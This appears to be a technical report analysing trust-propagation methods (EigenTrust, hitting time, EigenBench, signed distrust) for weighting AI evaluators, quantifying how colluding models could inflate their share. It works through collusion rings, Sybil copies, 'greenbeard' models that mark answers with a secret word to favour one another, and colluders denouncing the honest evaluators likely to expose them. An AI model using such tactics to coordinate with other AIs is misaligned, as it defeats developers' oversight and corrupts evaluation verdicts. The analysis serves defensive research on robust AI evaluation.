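This can't exceed 1/a (6.7 for a 15% restart) because colluders can keep the walker inside the group only until the next jump, which comes after 1/a steps on average. Extra endorsements inside the group don't raise this limit. Twenty colluders that each endorse one other member keep the walker inside just as well as twenty that use all 380 possible edges.

The ceiling limits the damage, but it doesn't make the method better than an equal vote. The colluders are 20% of the panel, and their share of the weight is 1.9 times that with the even restart and 1.1 times with honest seeds. With an even restart, a group that endorses only its own members always holds at least as large a share of the trust as its share of the panel. Even if no honest evaluator endorsed a colluder, the group would hold 20% of the trust, because it would receive 20% of the restarts and pass none of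 its trust to outsiders. With honest seeds, the colluders hold less than 20% only if honest evaluators give them less than about 4.4% of their endorsement.

A more frequent restart lowers the colluders' share:

| Restart | Colluders' share, even restart | Colluders' share, honest seeds only | Ceiling on the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 49% | 20 |
| 15% | 38% | 22% | 6.7 |
| 30% | 28% | 10% | 3.3 |
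| 50% | 24% | 5% | 2 |

But a 50% restart to seeds gives the seeds at least half of all trust. The verdict would then depend largely on a few evaluators that the developer could have consulted directly. Cotronei and colleagues criticise EigenTrust for tending to favour pre-trusted members over everyone else. In the simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, however, the seeds scored above average but rarely ranked highest.

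The 5% figure also assumes that honest evaluators can usually recognise colluders. If the colluders work accurately until the item that matters, honest evaluators have no reason to endorse them less than anyone else, and a group of k colluders in a panel of 100 would get about k% of honest endorsement. With a 15% restart, the smallest group that can flip the verdict is then much smaller than under an equal vote:

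| Honest reports that are wrong | Equal votes | Even restart | Honest seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51 | 14 | 18 |
| 20% | 38 | 9 | 11 |
| 35% | 24 | 5 | 6 |

Propagation makes patient colluders more powerful because they receive trust at the normal rate and return none of it.

### The dispute over EigenTrust's resistance to collusion

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in a simulated file-sharing network of 60 ordinary peers, 3 trusted seeds and a varying number of malicious peers. Peers picked download sources at random, in proportion to the sources' trust scores, with a 10% chance of picking one with a score of zero so that newcomers could build a record. Ordinary peers shared bad files 5% of the time by mistake. In the main collusion test, malicious peers served only bad files, and each gave its whole endorsement to the next one in a ring. When 40% of peers were malicious,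 about 87% of downloads were bad without trust scores and about 10% with them.

This drop is impressive, but peers that serve only bad files earn almost no endorsements from honest ones. If the seeds are honest and no endorsements are misplaced, colluders get no trust in the two-group calculation, whatever they do among themselves. This result depends on the seeds, and Kamvar and colleagues say that without them the ring would have heavily boosted its members' scores.

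The attacks did more damage when malicious peers earned some honest endorsements. In a network of 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, the malicious peers did the most harm when they served good files half the time, which made 28% of downloads bad. In another test, some malicious peers ("spies") served only good files and passed the trust they earned to partners that served only bad ones. To cause 5,000 bad downloads, the group needed about 400 good uploads when it used spies and more than 1,000 when each member mixed good files with bad.

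Kamvar and colleagues also describe a peer that sends one infected file for every hundred requests, and say that EigenTrust doesn't address this threat. This is the closest of their scenarios to an evaluator that lies only about the release decision.

Later papers disagree about how much the simulations prove. Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls EigenTrust's claims of resistance false. In Traupman's simulated market, every member of a clique that exchanged top ratings rose in rank, and an attacker with 50 fake accounts more than doubled its score. These results are compatible with the original ones because Kamvar and colleagues counted bad downloads, while Traupman measured how far attackers could raise their own scores. Mutual endorsement multiplies whatever trust reaches a group from outside, so it helps peers with decent records a lot but barely helps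 peers that everyone else avoids.

In *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Donato, Paniccia and colleagues used the original simulation platform. They accept that EigenTrust copes with rings and with malicious peers that sometimes serve good files, but conclude that it performs badly against spies. In *Personalizing EigenTrust in the Face of Communities and Centrality Attack*, Chiluka, Andrade and colleagues (2012) found that, even with its trusted seeds, EigenTrust is also vulnerable when the network divides into communities.

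Fan and colleagues questioned the assumption that peers which share good files also rate others honestly. They repeated the ring test with good peers that sometimes gave dishonest ratings. When 40% of the good peers' ratings were dishonest and 10% to 30% of peers were malicious, EigenTrust led to more bad downloads than choosing sources at random. A rate of 40% is high for honest evaluators, but lenient AI reviewers would also raise colluders' weight by endorsing them.

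Li, Shen and Sapra report the most dramatic failure in *Collusion Detection in Reputation Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks*. They simulated 200 peers, including 3 trusted seeds and 8 colluders that rated each other in pairs. When the colluders served good files 60% of the time, they scored far higher than the seeds, which always served good files. When the colluders served good files only 20% of the time, their scores stayed low unless some of the seeds were also colluding. However, their formula for EigenTrust is a weighted sum of ratings that doesn't cap each rater's total. Each pair exchanged ten ratings per query cycle, which would count for much less if every peer had only one unit of endorsement to give. The experiment is therefore better evidence for capping totals than against EigenTrust.

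### Scores that ignore an evaluator's own endorsements

Under PageRank, an evaluator can raise its own score by choosing whom to endorse. Hopcroft and Sheldon show exactly where this gain comes from. Their results imply that

PageRank score of v = a × h / r

Here h is the probability that a walk from a restart reaches v before the next restart, and r is the probability that a walk leaving v restarts before it gets back to v. The endorsements that v gives affect only r. If they never lead back to v, r is 1. If v and a partner endorse only each other, the walk returns to v in two steps unless it restarts first, so r falls to 1 − 0.85², or 0.28. This loop makes v's score 3.6 times as high as it would be if r were 1.

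To fix this, Hopcroft and Sheldon drop r and use h as the score. They call this approach hitting time, because h determines how long a walker takes on average to reach v. Nothing that happens after the walker reaches v can change v's score, so v gains nothing from its own endorsements.

An evaluator can contribute at most its own score to another's, and by changing its endorsements it can take away only what it had contributed. It can't overtake anyone whose score is at least twice its own. Its total influence on all the others is at most 1/a times its own score, the same ratio that limits the gain from mutual endorsement.

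Hitting time stops an evaluator from profiting by sending the walker on a short loop back to itself. That might matter a good deal in online markets. In ratings from the auction site Overstock, Li and colleagues found suspected colluders only in pairs, never in closed groups of three or more.

But colluders can still raise one another's scores under hitting time, and a group of 20 loses little or none of its share. Suppose the developer computes h for everyone in the example panel and scales the scores to add up to 100%, with each honest evaluator spreading its endorsements evenly within each group. If every colluder endorses the other 19 equally, the group holds 34% of the total with an even restart and 19% with honest seeds. If the colluders endorse one another in a ring, as in the EigenTrust simulations, they hold 38% and 22%, the same as before. Hitting time doesn't count repeat visits,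 but these are rare in a ring of 20, where the walker has only a 4% chance of returning to where it entered before it restarts.

Hitting time also lets a group gain by adding members. When restarts are spread evenly across members, each new member receives a share of them and can direct the walker to its partners. Suppose a supplier has one evaluator in a panel of 100, with a hitting-time score of 0.05, and registers 20 modified copies of it. The copies receive a sixth of all restarts. The chance that a walk reaches one of the supplier's evaluators before restarting rises from 5% to 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.05, or 21%, without any new endorsement from an honest evaluator.

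Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016), in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, studied a version in which every walk starts from the member who wants the scores. New members then receive no restarts, and Liu and colleagues prove that adding fake members brings no benefit. In their simulations with 500 real agents, a single fake agent gave an attacker a large rise in rank under PageRank and ordinary hitting time, but not under the personalised version.

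They also tested how well the scores guided honest agents to reliable partners. The test had 100 real agents, including 20 attackers, and each real agent had rated 20 others. A plain average of ratings did better than PageRank and ordinary hitting time. Personalised hitting time beat the plain average only when each attacker had at least four fake agents.

The attackers in these simulations acted separately, and no honest agent endorsed a fake one. The colluders in the example panel, however, are real members that honest evaluators sometimes endorse. Even if the developer started every walk from an honest evaluator, a ring of 20 colluders would hold about 22% of the total score.

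## A test with language models that judge one another

EigenBench applies EigenTrust to language models, weighting each judge by its own score. Chang and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They wanted to measure traits such as kindness, which have no answer key. In the commentary *Notes on EigenBench*, a reader doubts that a kinder model is always a better judge of kindness, because having a trait may not help a model recognise it. For example, an excessively compliant model might inflate its ratings, while a more sophisticated one could recognise excessive compliance without being excessively compliant itself.

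### From comparisons to trust scores

Each run needs a group of models, a set of scenarios and a written list of criteria, which Chang and colleagues call a constitution. Their constitution for kindness has eight criteria, and most of their scenarios are questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. Data collection repeats four steps:

1. Two models answer the same scenario.
2. A judge, drawn at random from the same group of models, writes a reflection on how well each answer fits the constitution.
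3. The judge picks the better answer or declares a tie.
4. The judge compares the answers again in the opposite order. If it picks a different winner this time, the result counts as a tie.

The answering models never see the criteria, and the judge never sees the models' names. The reflections and the reversed order both matter because some judges favour an answer for its position. GPT 4.1 Nano chose whichever answer came first in 42% of pairs without the reflections, and still did so in 24% with them.

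To turn the comparisons into trust, Chang and colleagues use a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating contestants. It gives each contestant a strength, and the chance of beating an opponent is the contestant's share of their combined strength. In EigenBench, a model's strength also depends on the judge. If we leave out ties, judge i prefers model j to model k with probability

P_i(j beats k) = s_ij / (s_ij + s_ik), where s_ij = exp(u_i · v_j)

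Here v_j is the model's disposition, a list of numbers for how strongly its answers show various aspects of the constitution. The judge's lens, u_i, lists the weight the judge gives each aspect. The product u_i · v_j multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. A fitting procedure finds the lenses and dispositions that make the observed comparisons most likely, but it doesn't name the aspects.

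Suppose there are two aspects, warmth and fairness. Judge A gives more weight to warmth, with lens (1, 0.2), and judge B gives more weight to fairness, with lens (0.2, 1). The models' dispositions are (1, 0) for X, which is warm, (0, 1) for Y, which is fair, and (0.5, 0.5) for Z, which is a mixture. For judge A, the strengths of X, Y and Z are 2.72, 1.22 and 1.82, so A prefers X to Y 69% of the time.

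The judge's row of the trust matrix divides these strengths by their sum:

T_ij = s_ij / Σ_l s_il

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust from A | 47% | 21% | 32% |
| Trust from B | 21% | 47% | 32% |

The full model also estimates how readily each judge declares a tie. A judge that declares many ties spreads its trust more evenly.

EigenBench then computes the scores from T as EigenTrust does, but without a restart. Chang and colleagues interpret a model's score as the share of time it would spend as judge if each judge handed the role to the model whose answer it considered best. For display, they convert each score t_j to an Elo rating, 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t_j), where N is the number of models, so a model with an equal share of the trust (1/N) is rated 1500.

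A model's instructions can affect its score more than the choice of model does. Chang and colleagues gave each of five models five personas, including a Taoist and a corporate assistant, and scored all 25 combinations for kindness. The persona explained 79% of the variance in scores, and the model explained 21%. A supplier could therefore greatly change an evaluator's standing by changing its instructions, without replacing the model that the developer admitted to the panel.

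### Checks against an answer key and human judges

Chang and colleagues first tested the method on questions with right answers. They used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without the answer key. Compared with a ranking by actual accuracy, the resulting ranking had 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was about 0.77. A random ranking would do this well about once in a million times.

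| Model | GPQA accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Trust score | Rank by trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 84.0% | 1 | 7.4% | 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 75.8% | 3 | 6.8% | 8 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 72.9% | 4 | 7.6% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.1% | 8 | 7.2% | 5 |
| GPT 4o Mini | 40.2% | 14 | 5.3% | 14 |
| GPT 3.5 Turbo | 30.8% | 15 | 4.8% | 15 |

The method was much better at telling strong models from weak ones than at ordering the strong ones. Of the 12 reversed pairs, 11 were among the nine most accurate models. Those nine models form 36 pairs, of which a random ranking would reverse 18 on average.

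The scores would also make poor weights, because they are too close together. GPT 3.5 Turbo barely beat random guessing, yet it got 72% of an equal share, which is 6.7% for 15 models. Grok 3 Mini got only 1.5 times as much trust as GPT 3.5 Turbo, whereas Ai and colleagues' formula for independent evaluators, with four possible answers, would give it 9.5 times as much. Picking a model at random gives an average accuracy of 59.7%, and picking in proportion to trust raises that only to 61.3%.

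Because the scores were so even, the GPQA result is evidence that language models can recognise good answers, but it is not evidence that weighting the judges by trust helps. A plain average of the judges' opinions would probably have given a similar ranking. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a different method that estimates how reliable each judge is. That method ranked five models in the same order with and without weights, but the models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 and were easy to tell apart.

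Chang and colleagues checked the models' judgments of kindness against those of seven people, including some of the authors. Each person made roughly 400 comparisons between answers from eight models. The researchers then worked out how each judge, human or model, would divide its trust among the eight, and measured the distance between two judges by adding up the absolute differences between their allocations. This distance ranges from 0 for identical allocations to a maximum of 2. It averaged 0.3130 between a human and a model and 0.3133 between two humans. The researchers conclude that models approximate human judgments about as well as humans approximate one another.

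The human average includes seven zeros, because the formula also compares each person with themselves. Without those zeros, it is about 0.366, so the models were closer to the humans than the humans were to one another. But this is an easy standard to meet. EigenBench's final scores for the eight models are only about 0.19 from an equal split, so a gap of 0.31 between two judges is large. The humans' lenses also differed so much that their average was close to zero, which is the lens of a judge with no preferences. A judge that found all eight models equally kind might have matched the humans about as well.

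The models' peer judgments differed from their self-ratings. When Chang and colleagues asked the eight models to rate their own kindness from 1 to 7, Grok 4 gave itself a 7 but came sixth on EigenBench, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating, 6.13, and came third.

### The greenbeard test

Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent collusion if colluders can recognise one another's answers. Chang and colleagues tested this with "greenbeards", a term from evolutionary biology for individuals that carry a visible mark and favour others with the same mark.

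The test began with three ordinary personas: neutral, corporate and Taoist. Chang and colleagues then added zero to five identical greenbeards, all running on GPT 4.1 Mini, a small model. They prompted each greenbeard to include the word "plebeian" in every answer and, as a judge, to prefer answers containing it. If both answers or neither contained the word, the greenbeard was to judge by the constitution.

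The greenbeards' scores rose rapidly as their number grew, but the ordinary personas' scores changed little, even when greenbeards outnumbered them. *Measuring AI Values* (Levine, 2026), a talk by one of the EigenBench authors, lists "resists gaming" among the method's successes.

That is too generous, because we can't tell from the reported scores how much trust the ordinary personas lost. Chang and colleagues set the three scores relative to their group average. Suppose the personas hold 40%, 33% and 27% of the trust before any greenbeards join, and the greenbeards then take 90% of it. The personas are left with 4%, 3.3% and 2.7%. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives 40%, 33% and 27% again, so the scores look unchanged. The stable scores show only that the greenbeards did not much change how the three personas compared with one another.

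The greenbeards had no instruction to alter that either, since the prompt told them to judge fairly when neither answer contained the secret word. A group that had a particular rival could instead vote against it in every comparison. In the example panel, colluders would have good reason to vote this way against the evaluators most likely to expose them.

Chang and colleagues also noticed that greenbeards often failed to favour their own kind as instructed. They expect that a more forceful prompt would let greenbeards dominate the ranking once they became a majority. A simple calculation suggests that greenbeards that followed the instruction could dominate without a majority.

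Let m be the share of the ordinary judges' trust that goes to greenbeards, and q the share of the greenbeards' trust that goes to ordinary models. The scores settle when the trust flowing into the group equals the trust flowing out, which happens when the group holds m / (m + q) of the total. Suppose the ordinary judges find all the answers equally good. With two greenbeards among five models, m is 2/5. If a greenbeard picks an answer with the secret word over one without it 90% of the time, it treats the word as making an answer nine times as strong, so q is 3/(3 + 2 × 9), or 1/7. The two greenbeards then hold 74% of the trust. The same calculation gives the group's share in other cases:

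| How often a greenbeard picks the secret word | 1 greenbeard | 2 greenbeards | 5 greenbeards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no favouritism) | 25% | 40% | 63% |
| 90% | 50% | 74% | 91% |
| 99% | 89% | 96% | 99% |

At 99% obedience, a single greenbeard among four models would hold most of the trust. It would hold 72% of the trust even if the ordinary judges preferred ordinary answers to its own four times out of five. Without a restart, the outcome depends more on how reliably the colluders obey than on how many there are, and a supplier could train a model to obey more reliably than a short prompt makes it.

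A lone greenbeard can do this because EigenBench lets judges compare their own answers with others'. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) tests the effect of removing models' votes for themselves by ranking the models with and without those votes. In the greenbeard calculation, excluding each judge's own answers from its comparisons would bring a lone greenbeard back to 25%. Two greenbeards would still hold 94% at 99% obedience, because they could vote for each other.

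Collecting more comparisons reduces random variation in the scores, but it would not reveal collusion, because a colluding group's votes are consistent. In a run with 37 models, Chang and colleagues found that roughly quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the random variation. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) took 100 existing reports of one model's benchmark score and replaced between 10% and 50% of them with a single inflated figure. After outliers were filtered out, the confidence intervals became narrower even as the estimate moved further from its original value.

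Models may favour their own answers even without a secret word. Arena (2026), which runs a public leaderboard based on human votes, found that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. In EigenBench, favouritism within a company's family of models is less clear. Chang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13 Elo points higher when Claude 3.5 Haiku was also in the group, but Haiku scored 7 points lower when Sonnet was included.

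These weaknesses matter more once suppliers care about their scores. ValueArena (2026) is a public leaderboard built on the EigenBench method. *Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues) also ranks language models by having them all evaluate one another.

### A restart from human judgments

Chang and colleagues also describe a version of EigenBench with a restart, which limits what a disciplined group can gain. People judge the models' answers, and the same fitting procedure gives each person a list of trust shares. The restart works as in EigenTrust, except that trust is distributed according to the humans' shares. The scores depend only on the models at a restart of 0% and only on the humans at 100%. Each person can have a separate restart fraction.

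Unlike EigenTrust's trusted seeds, the humans are outside the group, so they take up none of the final weight. Every model also receives some trust at each restart, so a good evaluator with no chain of endorsements leading to it no longer gets a score of zero.

How well this works against collusion depends on whether people can recognise the colluders. In the example panel, with a 15% restart and honest evaluators giving 5% of their endorsement to colluders, a group that endorses only its own members would hold

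c = (0.0425 + 0.15g) / 0.1925

where g is the share of human trust that goes to the group. If the humans also give it 5%, the group holds 26% of the weight. If they can't tell colluders from anyone else and give it 20%, it holds 38%, the same as with an even restart.

Chang and colleagues tried the human restart with six models and two people and varied the fraction for each person. With no restart, the models' scores were generally between those of the two people. That is a good sign for honest models, but Chang and colleagues did not test the human restart against greenbeards.

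### What an experiment with negative edges would measure

Judges in EigenBench cannot express distrust of one another. Because s_ij is an exponential, it and every entry of the trust matrix are always positive. A judge that rejects a model's answer every time can push its trust in that model towards zero, but not below it. Each judge's trust must also add up to one, even if the judge finds every answer dishonest. A judge records a tie between two equally bad answers, just as it does between two equally good ones.

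Negative edges can't be taken directly from these comparisons, because one answer has to lose whenever there is no tie. If an edge counted as negative whenever a judge preferred a model's answers less than half the time, random variation would produce negative edges even among 80 equally good evaluators. The judges would need to rate each answer on its own, perhaps from −1 for dishonest to +1 for reliable, with 0 for no opinion.

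Chang and colleagues already plan to try direct ratings to save money. The number of possible comparisons grows with the cube of the number of models, while the number of direct ratings grows with its square. A panel of 100 models would have about a million possible comparisons per scenario, but only about 10,000 direct ratings.

The blog post by Aaronson that inspired EigenBench already included a signed version of the idea. It describes a simulation by the student Tyler Singer-Clark in which bots repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with one another. A bot earned credit for cooperating with bots that had high scores. When cooperation ranged from 0 to 1, the bot that always cooperated came first, as the mathematics guarantees. When it ranged from −1 to 1, a bot also earned credit for refusing to cooperate with bad bots. The bot that always cooperated then fell below the median, and a bot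 that retaliated only after two defections came first.

A bot's score in that simulation depended on how it treated others, whereas a model's score in EigenBench depends on how others judge it. An experiment on evaluators could measure both to test whether signed scores penalise judges that endorse everyone, including colluders.

GPQA would suit such an experiment because it has an answer key. The experimenters could add a group of colluders, built on several different underlying models and told to promote the same wrong answers on chosen questions, and check how often they obey. They could then use one set of ratings to compare three weightings: equal weights, weights from endorsements alone, and weights from endorsements and denunciations together. For each weighting and group size, they would report the colluders' share of total trust, without pinning any scores, and how often the weighted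 vote reaches the wrong answer. *Notes on EigenBench* suggests including populations in which every model but one is misaligned.

The experimenters would also need to vary the number of denunciations separately for honest and colluding judges. If honest judges rarely denounce anyone, as the experiments on lenient reviewers suggest, most negative edges would come from the colluders, and using them could make the weights worse. The experimenters could find the point at which using negative edges stops improving the weights by having the colluders first only praise one another, and then also denounce the most accurate honest models.

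*RankJudge* (2026) also scores judges with a random walk, but its walk moves between judges and questions with known answers. It favours judges that solve questions on which strong judges fail. The judges never rate one another, so they can't gain from mutual endorsement. Running this method on the same GPQA questions would show how much accuracy the signed scores lose by not using the answer key.

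## Three ways to propagate distrust

Algorithms for passing distrust along a graph go back to Guha and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first computational study to propagate distrust. They estimated how much each member should trust every other member, so two members can have opposite views of a third, whereas EigenTrust gives each member a single score that applies for everyone.

The method keeps endorsements in one table, T, and denunciations in another, D. In the simplest case, each endorsement or denunciation is recorded as a 1, and T − D is the usual signed table. Unlike EigenTrust, the method doesn't divide each row by its total.

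### Four ways to infer trust

Most members rate only a few others, so the method has to fill in the missing opinions. It does this with four kinds of inference. Take four evaluators, P, Q, R and S. P endorses Q, Q endorses R, and S endorses both R and P. Each inference then leads to a new conclusion:

| Inference | Matrix | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct propagation | M | P endorses Q, and Q endorses R | P should trust R |
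| Co-citation | MᵀM | Q and S both endorse R, and S also endorses P | Q should trust P |
| Transpose trust | Mᵀ | Q and S both endorse R | Q should trust S |
| Trust coupling | MMᵀ | P endorses Q, and Q and S both endorse R | P should trust S |

M is the table of known opinions, and Mᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying M by the matrix in the second column gives the inferred opinions. For direct propagation, the product is M·M, and its entry for P's view of R is Σ_j M_Pj M_jR. Only Q links P to R, so the entry is 1 × 1 = 1.

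The four matrices can also be combined into one. The mixture that did best overall in the experiments was

C = 0.4M + 0.4MᵀM + 0.1Mᵀ + 0.1MMᵀ

C^k chains k inferences together. Guha and colleagues either keep only the result of the last step or sum the results of all the steps, weighting the k-th by γ^k, with γ below 1, so that longer chains count for less.

### Ignoring distrust, applying it once or spreading it

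Distrust can enter this calculation in three ways:

1. **Trust only** ignores denunciations. M is T, and the result after k steps is C^k.
2. **One-step distrust** spreads trust first and then applies everyone's direct opinions, including denunciations, once. M is T, and the result is C^k (T − D).
3. **Full propagation** spreads trust and distrust together. M is T − D, and the result is C^k.

To compare them, let the same four evaluators form a chain, and use direct propagation alone. P endorses Q, Q denounces R, and R either endorses or denounces S. P has not rated R or S, so the method has to infer P's view of them:

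| Treatment | P's view of R | P's view of S if R endorses S | P's view of S if R denounces S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step distrust | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full propagation | −1 | −1 | +1 |

With trust only, P neither trusts nor distrusts R, even though P trusts Q and Q distrusts R. With one-step distrust, P also distrusts R, but the propagation stops there. R's opinion of S has no effect because no trust reaches R. Full propagation multiplies the signs along the chain, so P adopts the opposite of R's opinion of S.

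### The enemy's enemy

The +1 in the last column follows the proverb that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Guha and colleagues see a case for this if i distrusts j because j's values are the opposite of i's, since j's distrust of k then counts in k's favour. But they note that if i distrusts j for poor judgement, and j distrusts k for the same reason, i should distrust k strongly.

Multiplying signs can also make an evaluator distrust itself. Suppose R denounces S in the chain above and S denounces P, which closes the loop. The signs around the loop are +, −, − and −, so their product is −1. After four steps P distrusts itself, and after five its endorsement of Q has turned into distrust. Guha and colleagues warn that repeated propagation can overwhelm the opinions people actually stated.

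Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2010), in *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust*, add that when each member of a chain denounces the next, the verdict on the last member depends on whether the number of links is odd or even. They doubt that anybody reasons this way. They also warn against believing the opposite of what a self-serving source recommends, since such a source can say whatever serves its purpose.

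The alternative is to add the signs along a chain instead of multiplying them. Guha and colleagues do this by replacing each entry m with exp(m) where an opinion exists and leaving the rest at 0. An endorsement becomes 2.72 and a denunciation 0.37. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so a chain of two endorsements scores e² = 7.39, a mixed chain scores 1, and the enemy's enemy, reached through two denunciations, now ranks last at e⁻² = 0.14.

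However, every opinion is now a positive number, and the values of different chains are added together. Fifty-five chains of two denunciations would outweigh one chain of two endorsements. Even one chain of two denunciations puts an evaluator above a stranger, who gets 0. Adding a constant to every entry causes the same problem. None of the schemes in the Epinions experiment used the additive version, so we can't tell from its results which version predicts better.

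Later counts on Epinions favour the additive reading. Tang, Hu and Liu (2014), in *Is Distrust the Negation of Trust?*, looked at cases where one user distrusts a second, the second distrusts a third, and the first has also rated the third. These ratings of an enemy's enemy were distrust about 3.6 times as often as ratings in general. Although 59.7% of them were trust, this doesn't support the proverb, because 88.7% of all ratings in the data were trust. For a friend's friend, 97.8% of ratings were trust.

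*Predicting Positive and Negative Links in Online Social Networks* (Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg, 2010) reached a similar result by training a model to predict the sign of a rating from the ratings around it. On Epinions, the technology site Slashdot and votes on Wikipedia administrators, the model learned to count a chain of two denunciations as evidence of distrust. Structural balance, a theory from social psychology, predicts instead that the enemy of an enemy is a friend.

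Some newer algorithms use adjustable parameters to control how distrust spreads. *Self-Explainable Graph Transformer for Link Sign Prediction* (2024) uses a random walker that carries a plus or minus sign and flips it at each negative edge. One parameter sets how much weight to give the assumption that an enemy's enemy is a friend, and another does the same for the assumption that an enemy's friend is an enemy. The evidence from Epinions suggests giving the first assumption little weight.

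### The Epinions experiment

Epinions paid its reviewers according to how many people read their reviews, which led to many attempts to game the site. Partly for this reason, the site began letting users declare distrust of one another about six months after its launch. The network that Guha and colleagues obtained has 131,829 users and 841,372 edges, of which 85.29% represent trust.

Guha and colleagues tested 81 schemes by hiding each of 3,250 edges in turn and using each scheme to predict the hidden edge's sign from all the others. The schemes cover every combination of the three treatments of distrust, three ways of combining the steps, three sets of inferences (direct propagation alone, co-citation alone, or all four) and three rules for rounding the final score to trust or distrust. Always predicting trust would be wrong on only about 15% of the edges, so they also report errors on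 a balanced subset, with 498 edges of each sign, where it would be wrong half the time.

The table shows the settings that gave the best result and one of the combinations where full propagation did badly. Both keep only the result after 20 steps.

| Treatment | All four inferences, majority rounding: all edges | Balanced subset | Direct propagation only, global rounding: all edges | Balanced subset |
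|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 7.7% | 18.0% | 15.3% | 50.0% |
| One-step distrust | 6.4% | 14.7% | 11.9% | 25.1% |
| Full propagation | 7.9% | 18.0% | 36.5% | 45.2% |

One-step distrust had the lowest error of all 81 schemes, at 6.4% on all edges and 14.7% on the balanced subset. It made about 42 fewer errors in 3,250 predictions than trust-only propagation at the same settings. The advantage is smaller when trust-only propagation uses its own best settings. Its lowest error was 7.4% on all edges and, with different settings, 15.2% on the balanced subset.

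The rounding rule mattered more than the treatment of distrust. Global rounding labels a fixed fraction of the highest scores as trust, set by the ratio of trust to distrust in the whole network. Local rounding uses the ratio in the user's own ratings. Majority rounding sorts the unknown person and everyone the user has rated by computed score, then predicts the majority label of the people ranked nearest to the unknown person. For the best scheme, switching from global to majority rounding cut the error from 9.6% to 6.4% on all edges and from 25.3% to 14.7% on the balanced subset.

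Majority rounding also brings distrust into the "trust only" schemes, because it uses the user's own distrust ratings. With global rounding, those schemes did no better than predicting trust every time. A developer who uses the scores directly as weights does no rounding, so the panel would not get this benefit.

Full propagation over direct edges had an error of up to 36.8%, more than double that of always predicting trust. Long chains probably cause most of the extra error, since a 20-step product of signs is weak evidence of what one person thinks of another. When the scheme added up all the steps with γ at 0.5, the 36.5% error in the table fell to 10.2%.

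Long chains could add little in any case, because most of the test pairs were only two steps apart. Leskovec and colleagues did not use propagation. Their model used counts of the ratings each user had given and received, and the patterns formed by the two users' common neighbours. It was wrong on 6.58% of a balanced set of Epinions edges, and on 11.45% when it used the counts alone. They limited this test to pairs with at least 25 common neighbours, which may have been easier to predict than the edges that Guha and colleagues hid. *A Scalable Inter-edge Correlation Modeling in CopulaGNN for Link Sign Prediction* (2026), which still uses Epinions as a benchmark, states that the field has no standard way of running such tests.

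Tang, Hu and Liu tested the three treatments on a different task, predicting which users would later come to trust each other. One-step distrust did 6% better on average, in relative terms, than using trust alone, and usually did slightly better than full propagation. They also tried to identify distrusted pairs from the lowest trust scores, and did worse than random guessing. Most pairs with low scores were strangers. A developer who wants negative edges therefore has to collect them rather than infer them from low trust scores.

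These experiments all test how well a scheme predicts what people will say about one another, not whether it identifies who deserves trust. If two colluders endorse each other and the test hides one of those endorsements, a scheme that predicts trust is scored as correct. Some Epinions users were surely gaming the site, but Guha and colleagues had no list of them and did not add a planned attack.

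Later researchers have tested trust prediction under attack. In *CAT*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) inserted malicious links into Epinions data, numbering 5% to 20% of the original links. The attacks followed the design of *TrustGuard* (2023), in which groups of attackers praise some members and disparage others. They tested three neural networks that predict trust by having each one rank a real trust link against 100 distrusted pairs. Accuracy for users already seen in training fell by up to 14.3% for Medley, 8.6% for TrustGuard and just under 1% for CAT.

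These figures measure accuracy across the network, so they don't show how much trust the attackers gained. At some levels of attack, CAT predicted better than before the attack, apparently because the false links connected separate parts of the network. The choice of attackers can also make detection easier. *DGTEN* (2025) simulates false praise for members that already receive more distrust than trust, whereas colluders in the example panel may have excellent records.

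### What colluders gain under each treatment

If the developer ignores distrust and uses direct propagation with a 15% restart, the colluders in the example panel hold the same share of trust as under EigenTrust. If honest evaluators give the colluders 5% of their endorsement, that share is 38% with an even restart and 22% with honest seeds. The other three inferences also follow endorsements backwards, so a colluder can also gain trust by endorsing honest evaluators, which it can do as often as it likes.

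Suppose each honest evaluator endorses 16 other honest evaluators at random and no colluders. Each colluder endorses its 19 partners and 16 random honest evaluators. Under co-citation, an honest evaluator's trust in a colluder depends on how many endorsements it shares with that colluder's partners. It shares 3.2 on average with each of the 19, so it gives the colluder a score of about 61. It gives an honest evaluator it has not rated about 60, so the two look about equally trustworthy even though no honest evaluator endorsed a colluder. Capping the total weight of each evaluator's endorsements at one unit would reduce the colluder's score to about a quarter of the unrated honest evaluator's.

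Under one-step distrust, honest denunciations can push the whole colluding group below zero, but mutual endorsement makes this much harder. Suppose each evaluator has one unit of endorsement and a separate unit of denunciation, and trust spreads by direct propagation with an even restart. The colluders hold 38% of the trust before any denunciation counts. In the final step they receive 0.41 in endorsements, 0.38 from one another and 0.03 from honest evaluators. The honest evaluators hold the other 62% of the trust, so they must direct 0.41/0.62, or about 65%, of their denunciation at the group to cancel those endorsements. If the colluders had spread their endorsements as honest evaluators do, about 5% would have been enough. With honest seeds, mutual endorsement raises the requirement to 33%.

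The group's inflated trust also strengthens its denunciations. With the even restart, the colluders control 38% of all denunciation, enough to cancel the final scores of 50 of the 80 honest evaluators.

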